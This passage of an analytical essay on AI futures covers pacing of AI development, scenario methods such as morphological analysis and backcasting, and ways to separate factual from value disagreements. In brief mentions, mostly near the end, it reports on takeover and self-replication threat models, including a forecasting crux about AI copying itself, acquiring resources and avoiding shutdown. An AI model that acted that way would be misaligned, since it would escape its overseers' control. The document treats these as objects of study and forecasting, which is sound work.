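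Changes in what companies do are stronger evidence. OpenAI recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because existing researchers moved to that work. The growth sped up after the Hugging Face attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But neither change slows capability progress, and OpenAI released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in late November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

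#### What holds pacing back

Competition between the companies is the most obvious weight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories admit no lab can slow down alone. Existing law makes it harder for them to slow down together. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

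Rivalry between the United States and China weighs at least as heavily. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That charge has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so he is asking for China's cooperation while trying to keep it behind. American voters could also be an obstacle, since only 34% in Fathom's survey supported international cooperation that required the US to cede control.

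Any agreement would also depend on verification, which is weak even under friendly conditions. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it data on unreleased models and let it interview staff, but had the right to censor non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is fair, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the result. A government would be unlikely to accept that from a rival.

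The measurements are also too rough. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the old rate, but the range is 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty barred companies from improving their models at more than twice the old rate, nobody could tell whether Anthropic was complying. OpenAI has proposed another measure, its models' perplexity (how badly they predict text) during initial training. Perplexity is probably easier to calculate, but companies would still have to report it honestly.

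Models that anyone can download, called "open-weights" models, would be even harder to pace, because once a company has published one, there is no single place where an evaluator can monitor it. A few days before the pacing letter, many AI companies signed a different letter in favour of open-weights models, though Anthropic did not.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on September 29, belongs partly in this corner. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

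- controls inside each company, to monitor models and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports

The external evaluator resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps. But the accord is voluntary, names no common auditor or testing method, and does not limit anyone's pace. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new legal requirements. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, interprets it as endorsing light regulation at a time when many people were calling for more.

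Different parts of the accord belong in different corners. The promise of outside evaluation is a small push towards pacing, but the accord's voluntary form works against it, especially if politicians treat a one-page promise as a reason not to pass a law.

### Factors that change corner

| Factor | Rapid development | AI as a tool | Deliberate pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Push: pays for larger systems | Weight: investors expect AI that does whole jobs | Weight: delay postpones the returns |
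| Regulation | Weight: adds costs and limits | Push, if it restricts autonomy | Push: can bind every company at once |
| Longer task horizons | Push: AI can do more of the work | Weight: makes constant supervision more costly | Push: strengthens the case for more time |
| US–China rivalry | Push: each side wants to be first | Weight: autonomous systems may give an advantage | Weight: each side fears the other won't slow down |
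| Hugging Face attack | Weight: makes limits more popular | Push: shows the danger of autonomy | Push: shows that safety work is behind |

As with globalisation, the facts are the same in every column, but where capital spending belongs on the triangle depends on the future being mapped. A billion dollars spent on data centres is a push towards a future that requires more of them, and a weight against one that requires their owners to be patient.

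The reasons in the cells matter as much as the corners. Capital spending is a weight on Tool AI because of what investors think they bought. The data centres themselves can run a tool as easily as an autonomous agent. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an argument by Bareis and Katzenbach that national visions of AI reinforce themselves in this way, because investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept. If investors came to expect their returns from tools, the same spending would become a push. Anthropic's stock market listing probably makes its investors' expectations harder to change, because the company now answers to many more investors.

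Regulation is also too broad an entry. A federal law that set low standards and stopped states from setting higher ones would be regulation, but it would hinder pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage of Amodei's November essay in which he asks for a federal law that works as a floor. Competition law can hinder pacing too. Anyone filling in a triangle should name the particular law and say what it does.

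### The pacing triangle in January and December

Redrawing a dated triangle can show how the forces have changed, but only if the image at the top stays the same. Otherwise a change in what people want looks like a change in the forces.

This is a problem for pacing, since hardly any leaders of AI companies were asking for it in January 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, advised governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to keep racing. The best-supported demand at the time was the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people had signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Many of them would presumably have accepted pacing as a first step, but they had asked for a ban, a stronger measure than pacing, so their signatures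 are only indirect evidence of a pull towards pacing.

| | January 2026 | Start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull** | Weak inside the companies; outside them, over 50,000 signatures for a ban | More than 1,300 employees, with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in favour |
| **Push: task horizon** | 320 minutes | About a working week |
| **Push: incidents** | No attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face | The Hugging Face attack and several lesser incidents |
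| **Weight: verification** | No embedded evaluators | Evaluators at work in Anthropic, but heavy censorship of what they publish |
| **Weight: US–China rivalry** | Strong | Strong, with a hotline for reporting AI incidents |
| **Weight: commitments to investors** | Anthropic still private | Anthropic listed on the stock market |
| **Weight: government policy** | No accord | A voluntary accord, and Trump's refusal to slow down |

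METR changed its tasks between the two dates, so the horizon figures may not be directly comparable. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon grew about 7.5 times. This is roughly consistent with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would give a factor of about seven over ten months. The January measurement was also rough, because METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

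In the table, the pull and push have clearly grown, but the weight hasn't shrunk to match. Verification has improved slightly, and the hotline gives the two governments a small thing to cooperate on. But the American president has now publicly rejected a slowdown, and Anthropic has shareholders to satisfy. The growing push may even make pacing harder, because faster AI progress gives people less time to agree on how to slow it down, even though it gives them more reason to do so.

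It helps to record the steps between two dates. In June, Amodei was worried about how slowly governments moved, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. By September he had also concluded that AI companies should slow down. A reader who saw only the January and December columns might attribute the whole change to the Hugging Face attack, although part of it came earlier.

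The next good time to add a column is around the start of February 2027. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by then. Supporters of pacing could write down beforehand which entries they expect the report to change, to test whether their triangle helps them predict anything.

### Two placements a critic could dispute

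A critic could object to using METR's horizon as a push, particularly towards rapid development. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that it measures performance on benchmarks, where a computer can mark the answer right or wrong, and that real work is much messier. OpenAI's figures support him. METR's horizon suggests that the best models can do half of the tasks that take a person a week, but in October OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If three hours is typical of those tasks, the two task lengths differ more than tenfold.

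The two numbers measure slightly different things. OpenAI's tasks come from daily work, with its unclear instructions and missing context, while METR's come from a fixed set. Still, daily work is more relevant to how soon AI will transform the economy. Naam also finds that the length of real task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

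This objection weakens the entry but doesn't justify removing it. OpenAI's own success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so either series counts as a push by Inayatullah's test. It is fairest to list both, since they imply very different speeds. People who accept only METR's series will expect to need limits soon, while people who accept only OpenAI's may think limits won't be needed for years.

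The other doubtful placement is US–China rivalry as a weight on pacing. Weights are historical inertia, and the two countries have a long history of competing over trade and technology. But Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. If so, much of the rivalry over AI comes from a feared image of the future in which the other side wins. That image belongs in the pull corner, as a pull towards rapid development.

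Fisher and Severini analyse arguments about AI and don't measure what governments believe, so their mechanism is plausible but hasn't been shown to operate in Washington or Beijing. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins fits the mechanism well. The Global Times' complaint fits the older history better, because it is about American dominance in technology generally and would make sense even if AI turned out to be fairly ordinary.

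Which corner the rivalry goes in affects what supporters of pacing should do. If the rivalry is mainly inertia, they have to work around it, for instance by designing limits that both countries can check without trusting each other. If it is mainly fear of losing, they could try to change the image. Amodei's account of a swarm that takes over the internet might help, since both countries would lose. A hotline for AI incidents makes sense only to governments that already take such a possibility seriously.

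## Turning the forces into scenarios, forwards and backwards

A Futures Triangle doesn't show how its forces will interact. More capable AI might frighten voters into demanding limits, or it might make so much money that no government dares to impose any. A scenario's author has to choose one of these sequences and describe it in enough detail that others can object to particular steps.

People build exploratory scenarios by starting from present forces and working out what could happen. In backcasting, they start from a future that somebody wants and work out what would have to happen first.

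### What each direction can answer

Exploratory scenarios suit people who can't choose which future they get but have to be ready for it. A government can test a planned law against several scenarios and see where it fails. But the number of possible scenarios grows quickly. If events could go three ways each year, there would be 59,049 possible paths over ten years.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes backcasting as openly normative, because it begins with a future that at least some people would want. Participants imagine they already live in that future and explain how the world got there. Fixing the endpoint leaves fewer paths to consider and helps people who tend to imagine futures close to the present. Lempert and colleagues also think asking which future is most likely can make people passive, because it distracts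 them from asking what they would like and how to bring it about.

| | Exploratory scenarios | Backcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Present forces | A wanted future |
| Main question | What could happen, and would our plans survive it? | What would have to happen first, and who would have to do it? |
| What it can't show | Which future anyone wants | How likely the future is |

Suppose that supporters of a deliberate pace want the United States and China to be keeping to a binding limit on AI development by 2035. Working backwards from that goal, they would see that each government first needs a way to check on the other. That requires a measure precise enough to reveal cheating, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is far too rough. To get a better one, evaluators would have to try several measures inside different companies and publish enough for outsiders to judge the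 results. Companies could take the first step next year by agreeing on what evaluators may publish. Someone working forwards from the present might have started with a summit instead, before the two presidents had any way to verify a limit.

A chain like this shows how a future could come about, but people can easily mistake that for evidence that it probably will. Suppose the chain has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. The plan may still be worth trying if the goal matters enough, but calling it "another plausible future" alongside an exploratory scenario hides the difference between the two.

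People also make the opposite mistake, dropping a future they want because it wasn't among the exploratory scenarios. In an argument, "that won't happen" then starts to sound like "you shouldn't want that". It helps to label each scenario as built forwards or backwards, and to ask separately how likely it is and how much people would like it.

### Morphological analysis, step by step

Exploratory work needs some way to choose among all the possible stories. In morphological analysis, a group lists the factors that matter most, gives each a few possible states, and combines the states in every possible way. A triangle is a good source of factors, since any force whose future course is both important and uncertain can become one. For AI, a group might choose these four:

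| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Stalls; steady; accelerates |
| Who builds the most advanced AI | One international project; a few companies; many developers |
| Agreement between governments | None; voluntary; binding |
| Public response | Mostly accepting; divided; mostly hostile |

Four factors with three states each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The group then checks each pair of factors for states that can't occur together. "Who builds" and "agreement" have nine pairings. One international project couldn't be the only builder if governments had no agreement, and arguably couldn't be if the agreement were voluntary, because any company could ignore it. Each of these two pairings appears in nine combinations, one for every combination of the other two factors, so ruling out both removes 18 combinations and leaves 63.

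Later exclusions can overlap with earlier ones. If the group also ruled out one pairing of "pace" and "public response" that appears in nine combinations, only seven more would be removed, because two were already excluded. That would leave 56.

Whether a combination is "impossible" is often a matter of opinion, even though the arithmetic looks objective. Someone who thinks every company would join a voluntary project, perhaps because the project had the best computers, would put nine combinations back. The group should write its reason beside each exclusion so that people who disagree can find the reason.

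Sixty-three scenarios are too many to read, so the group has to use its judgement to pick a handful. There are about seven million ways to choose five of them, and a group might favour variety, danger or its minister's priorities. Inayatullah and Milojević avoid this problem in their Change Progression scenarios by fixing four degrees of change in advance. For a map of disagreement, a sensible rule is to include the future each camp most wants and the one it most fears, even if the mapmaker finds some of them far-fetched.

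### An exploratory project with nine factors

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which it developed between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine. They wanted factors that would change major decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. They dropped job losses, for instance, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

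Each of the nine factors was a yes-or-no question, which makes 512 combinations. One was whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

Yes-or-no questions are easy to combine but leave out intermediate cases. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic would probably count as a "no", as would a world where AI gives researchers no help. An agreement among companies in democratic countries, which is part of Amodei's plan, would also count as a "no". Much of the current argument about pacing is over arrangements that would be classified the same way as having no agreement.

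The Centre describes four exclusions, which together would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Some are based on plausibility. For example, it ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI can't automate AI research, because it thought neither government would see AI as an urgent matter of national security. But it also left out worlds where powerful open-weights models exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did this because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such worlds are unlikely. People working to make powerful AI open to everyone would therefore not find the future they want among the scenarios.

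The staff drew about ten storylines from the remaining combinations and revised them with help from outside experts. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several lead.

In "Plateau", one of the gradual scenarios, the leading company bets in 2027 on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people have time to adapt to smaller, cheaper models that do useful work. In the second, the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar model openly, a research group breaks its safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The technical failure therefore leads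 to the more pleasant world. Andreessen, who thinks any slowdown in AI leads to deaths, could accept every event in the first ending and still regard it as a tragedy.

The Centre consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and left out people with direct ties to industry so that commercial interests wouldn't influence the result. The experts' feedback substantially changed at least one scenario. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts suggested that the powers might settle into a long, guarded rivalry. The Centre kept both outcomes as separate endings, which is much more useful for mapping disagreement than averaging them into a single intermediate outcome.

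We learn less from the project about what people want. Its experts commented on plausibility, gaps and the behaviour of particular actors, and the public had no formal role. Readers can infer from titles such as "Silicon blackmail" which endings the writers disliked, but not who would disagree with them.

Some of the dates have also turned out to be wrong. In "Plateau", AI progress is levelling off by late 2026 and talk of an arms race has mostly faded. But METR's time horizon was still growing quickly in November 2026, and the rivalry with China is as strong as ever. AI progress could still stall later, but people who expect a plateau need to say when they now think it will begin.

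### Backcasting from 2045

On June 12, 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute brought 12 people to Washington for a day of backcasting combined with history. They included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with the organisers.

Backcasting often starts with a goal participants share. In RAND's earlier Road to Zero study, for example, all the participants wanted to eliminate US traffic deaths. But Lempert and colleagues report that the AI group had no consensus on what a flourishing world with AI would look like, so the organisers had to supply two versions of the year 2045.

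In the first, Rising Choir, there are two humanoid robots for every person, the world economy is twenty times larger, and an AI tool gathers public opinion so that billions of people can vote on anything from a local drinking fountain to a treaty. In The Singularis, humans with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

The participants split into two groups, one for each scenario, and imagined that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had unexpectedly made the world flourish. A journalist then interviewed each group's spokesperson about the book as though it were real. Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries: workers displaced by machines, the booms and crashes that came with technologies such as electricity, and the rise of monopolies. The groups then revised their paths.

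Participants spent much of the morning arguing with the scenarios. Some objected to the forecast of a twentyfold increase in the world economy over 20 years, which requires growth of about 16% a year. They pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity. Other objections were about values, such as that some people like working and want the status it brings. The Singularis group also raised a question of authority, asking who would decide which people could have enhancements.

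The same group did find a path to its future. Patients with chronic diseases would ask for AI enhancements as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually do far more than cure disease. This path is believable but slightly worrying, because nobody ever decides whether a society of enhanced humans is a good idea. If people voted on that question directly, the result might be very different from what they would accept through many separate decisions to help sick people.

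After the history session, the discussions broadened. One group asked how 20th-century institutions might have to change, and the other turned to regulation and the government's lack of technical expertise. Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped cause this shift. That may be right, but it may also have helped that participants had already had a whole morning to voice their objections. The organisers did not formally evaluate the workshop. They suggest that future workshops survey participants before and after, and give the historical cases to only some groups.

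Historical examples didn't settle the disagreements either. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed unionisation. People who already distrust regulators or monopolies can easily find a precedent for their view.

Lempert and colleagues hope that backcasting from several utopias will identify policies compatible with all of them. Such policies would be fairly easy to find for these two utopias, because both include a universal basic income and mass participation in government through AI. Someone who wants strong national governments, or a life with very little AI, would probably like neither utopia. The organisers also decided not to discuss existential risk, so the workshop couldn't show whether the paths to these futures are safe.

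### Two hopeful futures for 2035

AI Pathways, a 2025 project, lies somewhere between the two directions. The Foresight Institute describes the project's two futures for 2035 as plausible and says they are neither predictions nor endorsements. But in the launch post, the institute asks what it would take to reach them, which is a backcasting question.

One of the two is the Tool AI future. The other is "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which people speed up the development of technologies that protect them without relying on a central authority. In this future, local solar and battery systems earn money by selling services to the electricity grid, and they can disconnect and keep supplying power when the grid fails. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts, then revised them over several rounds of feedback.

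The Foresight Institute chose these two scenarios because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail. That is a good reason to write them, but it also makes them a poor guide to the range of possible futures. A reader who sees only these two might conclude that the main choice is between two fairly pleasant worlds.

The institute and the forecasting site Metaculus published questions about milestones in each scenario. These questions help separate likelihood from desirability, because people who disagree about whether the Tool AI future is desirable can still estimate the chance that a milestone will happen by a certain date. If their estimates are similar, they disagree about something other than the milestone's likelihood. However, the project's $5,000 prize was for the best comments, so it rewarded good arguments more directly than accurate forecasts.

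The comments on the Effective Altruism Forum show how detail exposes disagreements. One reader liked several parts of the d/acc scenario but objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of electricity, and that growing food in containers under artificial light is inefficient. Both objections are about feasibility, and battery prices will eventually settle the first. In the scenario, rich communities have good backup systems while poor ones stay vulnerable, which the same reader found reasonable to expect. Cheaper batteries might narrow that gap, but people would still disagree about how much inequality to accept in exchange for less central control.

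Several of the d/acc contributors, such as Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, work on decentralised technology. They know the subject well, but a sceptic would probably have written a different scenario. It would have been interesting to read how someone who favours a single international AI project thinks d/acc might go wrong.

### Do fictional scenarios mislead policymakers?

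Policymakers now use simulations, war games, worst-case planning and even science fiction to think about AI. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* criticizes this habit, which it calls "futurethink", mainly for asking what is possible and how large the impact would be instead of how probable an outcome is. According to Brookings, this approach avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities but is open to many other biases, so policymakers should use it judiciously.

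A vivid story is easy to remember, and extra detail tends to make a story more convincing even though each detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. A minister who reads about hackers paralysing a city may spend more on that threat than on a duller one that is ten times as likely.

The Centre for Future Generations chose not to give likelihoods for its scenarios, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously and look at the decisions that lead to it. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, since people who are told that a scenario has a 5% chance may stop reading. But one of the Centre's main conclusions, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is still a judgement of likelihood. Such judgements would be more useful with numbers, even rough ones, because readers who disagreed could then say by how much.

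### Does history make advanced AI look inevitable?

Any scenario that runs for decades needs an assumption about how technology develops. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, believes progress as a whole is exponential. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he thinks each one builds on the last, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the 2040s. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that overall progress follows an S-curve too.

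Early data can't settle this argument. A standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 10% lower, which is much less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI progress. At 50%, it is half as high as the exponential, and the difference is easy to see.

Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AI will inevitably transform society rests more on a view of history than on technical knowledge. People who hold it have to assume that non-biological intelligence is possible, that very long stretches of history are a good basis for prediction, and that innovation will keep overcoming obstacles. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the last assumption is far from certain, because research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, research effort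 would have to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep producing ideas at the same rate.

People who believe an outcome is inevitable may rule out other futures before anyone has compared them. In the example with four factors, a group that was certain AI would never stall would delete 21 of the 63 combinations. It would also see little point in backcasting from a future without AGI.

There are good replies to this criticism. Fisher and Severini themselves accept that the weaker view, that a transformation is likely but not certain, may be defensible. Forecasts for the next few years don't need a law of history, because they can use recent measurements of what AI does. AI agents might also supply the extra research effort needed to offset falling productivity. And people who fit S-curves make mistakes too. Modis estimated that internet use would level off at around 72%, but it has since reached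 about 92% in the United States.

### Would people really just let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different complaint, about scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control of its future. He examines two from 2025. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption pile up until society collapses. In the one by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI replaces them.

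Jedlička credits both with looking beyond the technology, but he thinks they leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. The feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and hardly anyone organises to stop it. Historically, people have fought back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI.

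Jedlička expects that some people will come to depend on AI for their income and defend it, while others will lose their jobs or independence and oppose it. The conflict could begin before AI is especially powerful. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that happens because people expect a technological breakthrough. The conflict could slow or stop AI, so expecting a breakthrough could help prevent it.

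The criticism also applies to the Centre for Future Generations' project. Its original 25 factors included public backlash, but the project dropped it because backlash matters mainly by making other things more likely, such as an international agreement. The finished scenarios include protests, but in the bad ending of "Plateau", for example, they start after the dangerous model is online and nobody can take it back. A group that included public response as a factor, as in the example above, would have to consider what happens when the protests come first.

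Defenders of the gradual scenarios can answer that resistance often fails. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Kulveit and his co-authors expect little successful rebellion because governments could use AI to strengthen their security forces. So the two sides partly disagree about whether protest would work, and pointing out that protest is likely doesn't resolve that. Jedlička also admits he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a full procedure for building scenarios.

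### Pairing AI scenarios with scenarios of society

In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) recommend writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society, organisation or group that will use it, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each social one. They got the idea from asking what would have happened if physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s. The same bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, when Germany and Japan were becoming more aggressive and there were no Cold War blocs to deter each other.

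Their worked example is less dramatic. An AI system that finds hidden connections between academic fields could speed up joint research at a university that already rewards it, but would change very little at one where departments guard their budgets. A forecast of the software's abilities alone would miss most of what determines its effect.

The method is useful for disagreements because people often argue about an AI future while imagining different societies around it. In the Tool AI scenario, for example, public funds pay citizens a dividend. This could make people freer in a country with independent courts and honest officials, but a ruling party that controlled the fund could threaten to cut off anyone who joined a protest. A supporter and an opponent of Tool AI might agree about both countries but be picturing different ones.

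Virmajoki and Laakkonen also point out that something is a collapse only from the point of view of people in a particular situation. Rapid AI progress could look like growth to an engineer and collapse to someone whose profession disappears. A group could therefore ask several kinds of people to describe the same pairing and record where their descriptions differ.

Five AI scenarios and four societies make 20 pairings, so someone has to choose again which ones to develop. Writing the two sets separately is also somewhat artificial. War shaped how governments used the atomic bomb, but it was also why the United States paid for the Manhattan Project. After placing an AI scenario in a society, a group should ask whether that society would have built this AI.

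## Telling disputes of fact from disputes of value

Evidence can help people who disagree about what will happen with AI, but may not help if they disagree about what would be good. To find out which kind of disagreement they have, people can look for their cruxes. A crux is a belief or value that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion.

### Three questions behind people's preferences

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that people often think they disagree about which future to aim for when they actually disagree about something more basic. It names three matters that keep coming up.

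Which long-run AI future people prefer depends partly on what they believe to be true. The AI threat someone fears most affects how much concentrated power they will accept. So does their view of whether attack or defence will have the advantage. If defence has it, many independent powers can live side by side, but if attack has it, someone might reluctantly prefer a single dominant power because nothing else would last. People may also disagree about whether moral truth exists and whether a capable enough mind could discover it. If both are true, it makes more sense to let one very capable AI work out what is right. Otherwise, it looks safer to keep many communities with different values.

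Only one of these questions is mostly factual, which limits how far research can settle arguments about the long-run future. That question, about the balance between attack and defence, is really several, because defence might have the advantage against hackers but not against engineered viruses. Whether anyone can discover moral truth is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and whether any are true. No measurement of AI systems will answer it. The question about threats isn't purely factual, because how much someone fears a threat depends on how likely they think it is and how bad they think it would be. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore fear different things.

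The claim is also one person's observation, with no survey behind it. Researchers could test it by asking a few hundred people about threats, attack and defence, and moral truth, then checking how well their answers predict which vision they choose. The answers would probably mispredict some people's choices. A liberal pluralist, for example, could believe that an AI might discover moral truth but deny that it had any right to impose that truth. As an example of a philosophical question, the author asks whether permanent human disempowerment is bad if AI successors flourish. Someone could have firm views on all three matters and still not know how to answer that.

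### What would you want if the facts were settled?

A conditional preference is what someone would want if a stated fact were settled one way or the other. Asking for conditional preferences is the most direct way to separate beliefs from values, because it removes the uncertainty about that fact.

The post's author favours liberal pluralism, but says in an appendix that they would reconsider if technology that favours defence couldn't exist in time. The author thinks centralisation might be inevitable in a world that favours attack, and that the best hope would then be for the right entity to end up in charge and still be able to correct its mistakes. So the author's preference depends at least partly on a question of fact.

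Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose three people, X, Y and Z, must choose between a world where power is concentrated and one where it is distributed. Each person rates both worlds from 0 to 100, first assuming that attack has the advantage and then assuming that defence does.

| | If attack has the advantage | If defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y: concentrated power | 60 | 40 |
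| X and Y: distributed power | 20 | 80 |
| Z: concentrated power | 20 | 10 |
| Z: distributed power | 30 | 80 |

X and Y give identical ratings, so their values are the same as far as this choice goes. But X thinks there is a 0.7 chance that attack has the advantage, and Y thinks the chance is 0.3. Weighting the ratings by these chances gives:

X, concentrated: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54

X, distributed: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38

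Y, concentrated: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46

Y, distributed: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62

X therefore prefers concentrated power and Y prefers distributed power. They would switch at the chance p that makes the two worlds equally good:

60p + 40(1 − p) = 20p + 80(1 − p), so p = 0.5.

Z agrees with X that the chance is 0.7, but gives concentrated power only 17 points and distributed power 45. Even if Z were certain that attack had the advantage, distributed power would still score higher, by 30 points to 20, so no belief about attack and defence would change Z's choice.

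Evidence could completely settle the disagreement between X and Y, and it wouldn't have to be very strong. X's odds are 7 to 3 in favour of an attack advantage. An observation that is 7/3 (about 2.3) times as likely if defence has the advantage as if attack does would bring X to even odds, and anything stronger would change X's mind. The same applies to Y in the other direction.

Evidence could settle the disagreement between X and Z only if it showed that defence had the advantage, because X would then favour distributed power and agree with Z. If it showed that offence had the advantage, they would still disagree and would have to discuss why Z rates concentrated power so low.

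Y and Z both want distributed power, so they would look like allies in a poll. But convincing evidence that attack has the advantage would move Y, but not Z, to X's side. Anyone organising a coalition around distributed power would want to know in advance that they could lose Y's support this way.

We can also calculate how much learning the answer would be worth to each of them. If X could learn it before choosing, X would pick concentrated power in one case and distributed power in the other, for an expected rating of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66, which is 12 points more than the 54 X expects now. Y would also gain 12 points. Z would gain nothing, because Z would make the same choice either way. X and Y therefore have a good reason to jointly fund research on attack and defence, even though they are opponents. Z doesn't, at least for this decision.

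Z's 30 and X's 60 aren't on a common scale, so you can't use them to show that X cares more. The single probabilities may also be too precise. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die that you know has a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Suppose X could only say that the chance of an attack advantage was between 0.4 and 0.8. Because that range includes 0.5, X wouldn't have a settled preference yet, though Z would have one whatever the range.

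### An eight-week search for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 people in the concerned group were experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

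Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

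In this project, a crux was a question, usually one with an answer by 2030, that participants expected to change their forecast for 2100 the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. These average out to where she started:

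0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A crux is informative if its possible answers would move someone's view a long way in opposite directions. Nobody can expect in advance that their view will move in a particular direction, because they would then have reason to change it already. Even the question in this example is only about 5–10% as informative as an oracle who could say whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least this informative.

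The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a convergent crux, and they define a divergent crux as one whose answer would be expected to push people further apart.

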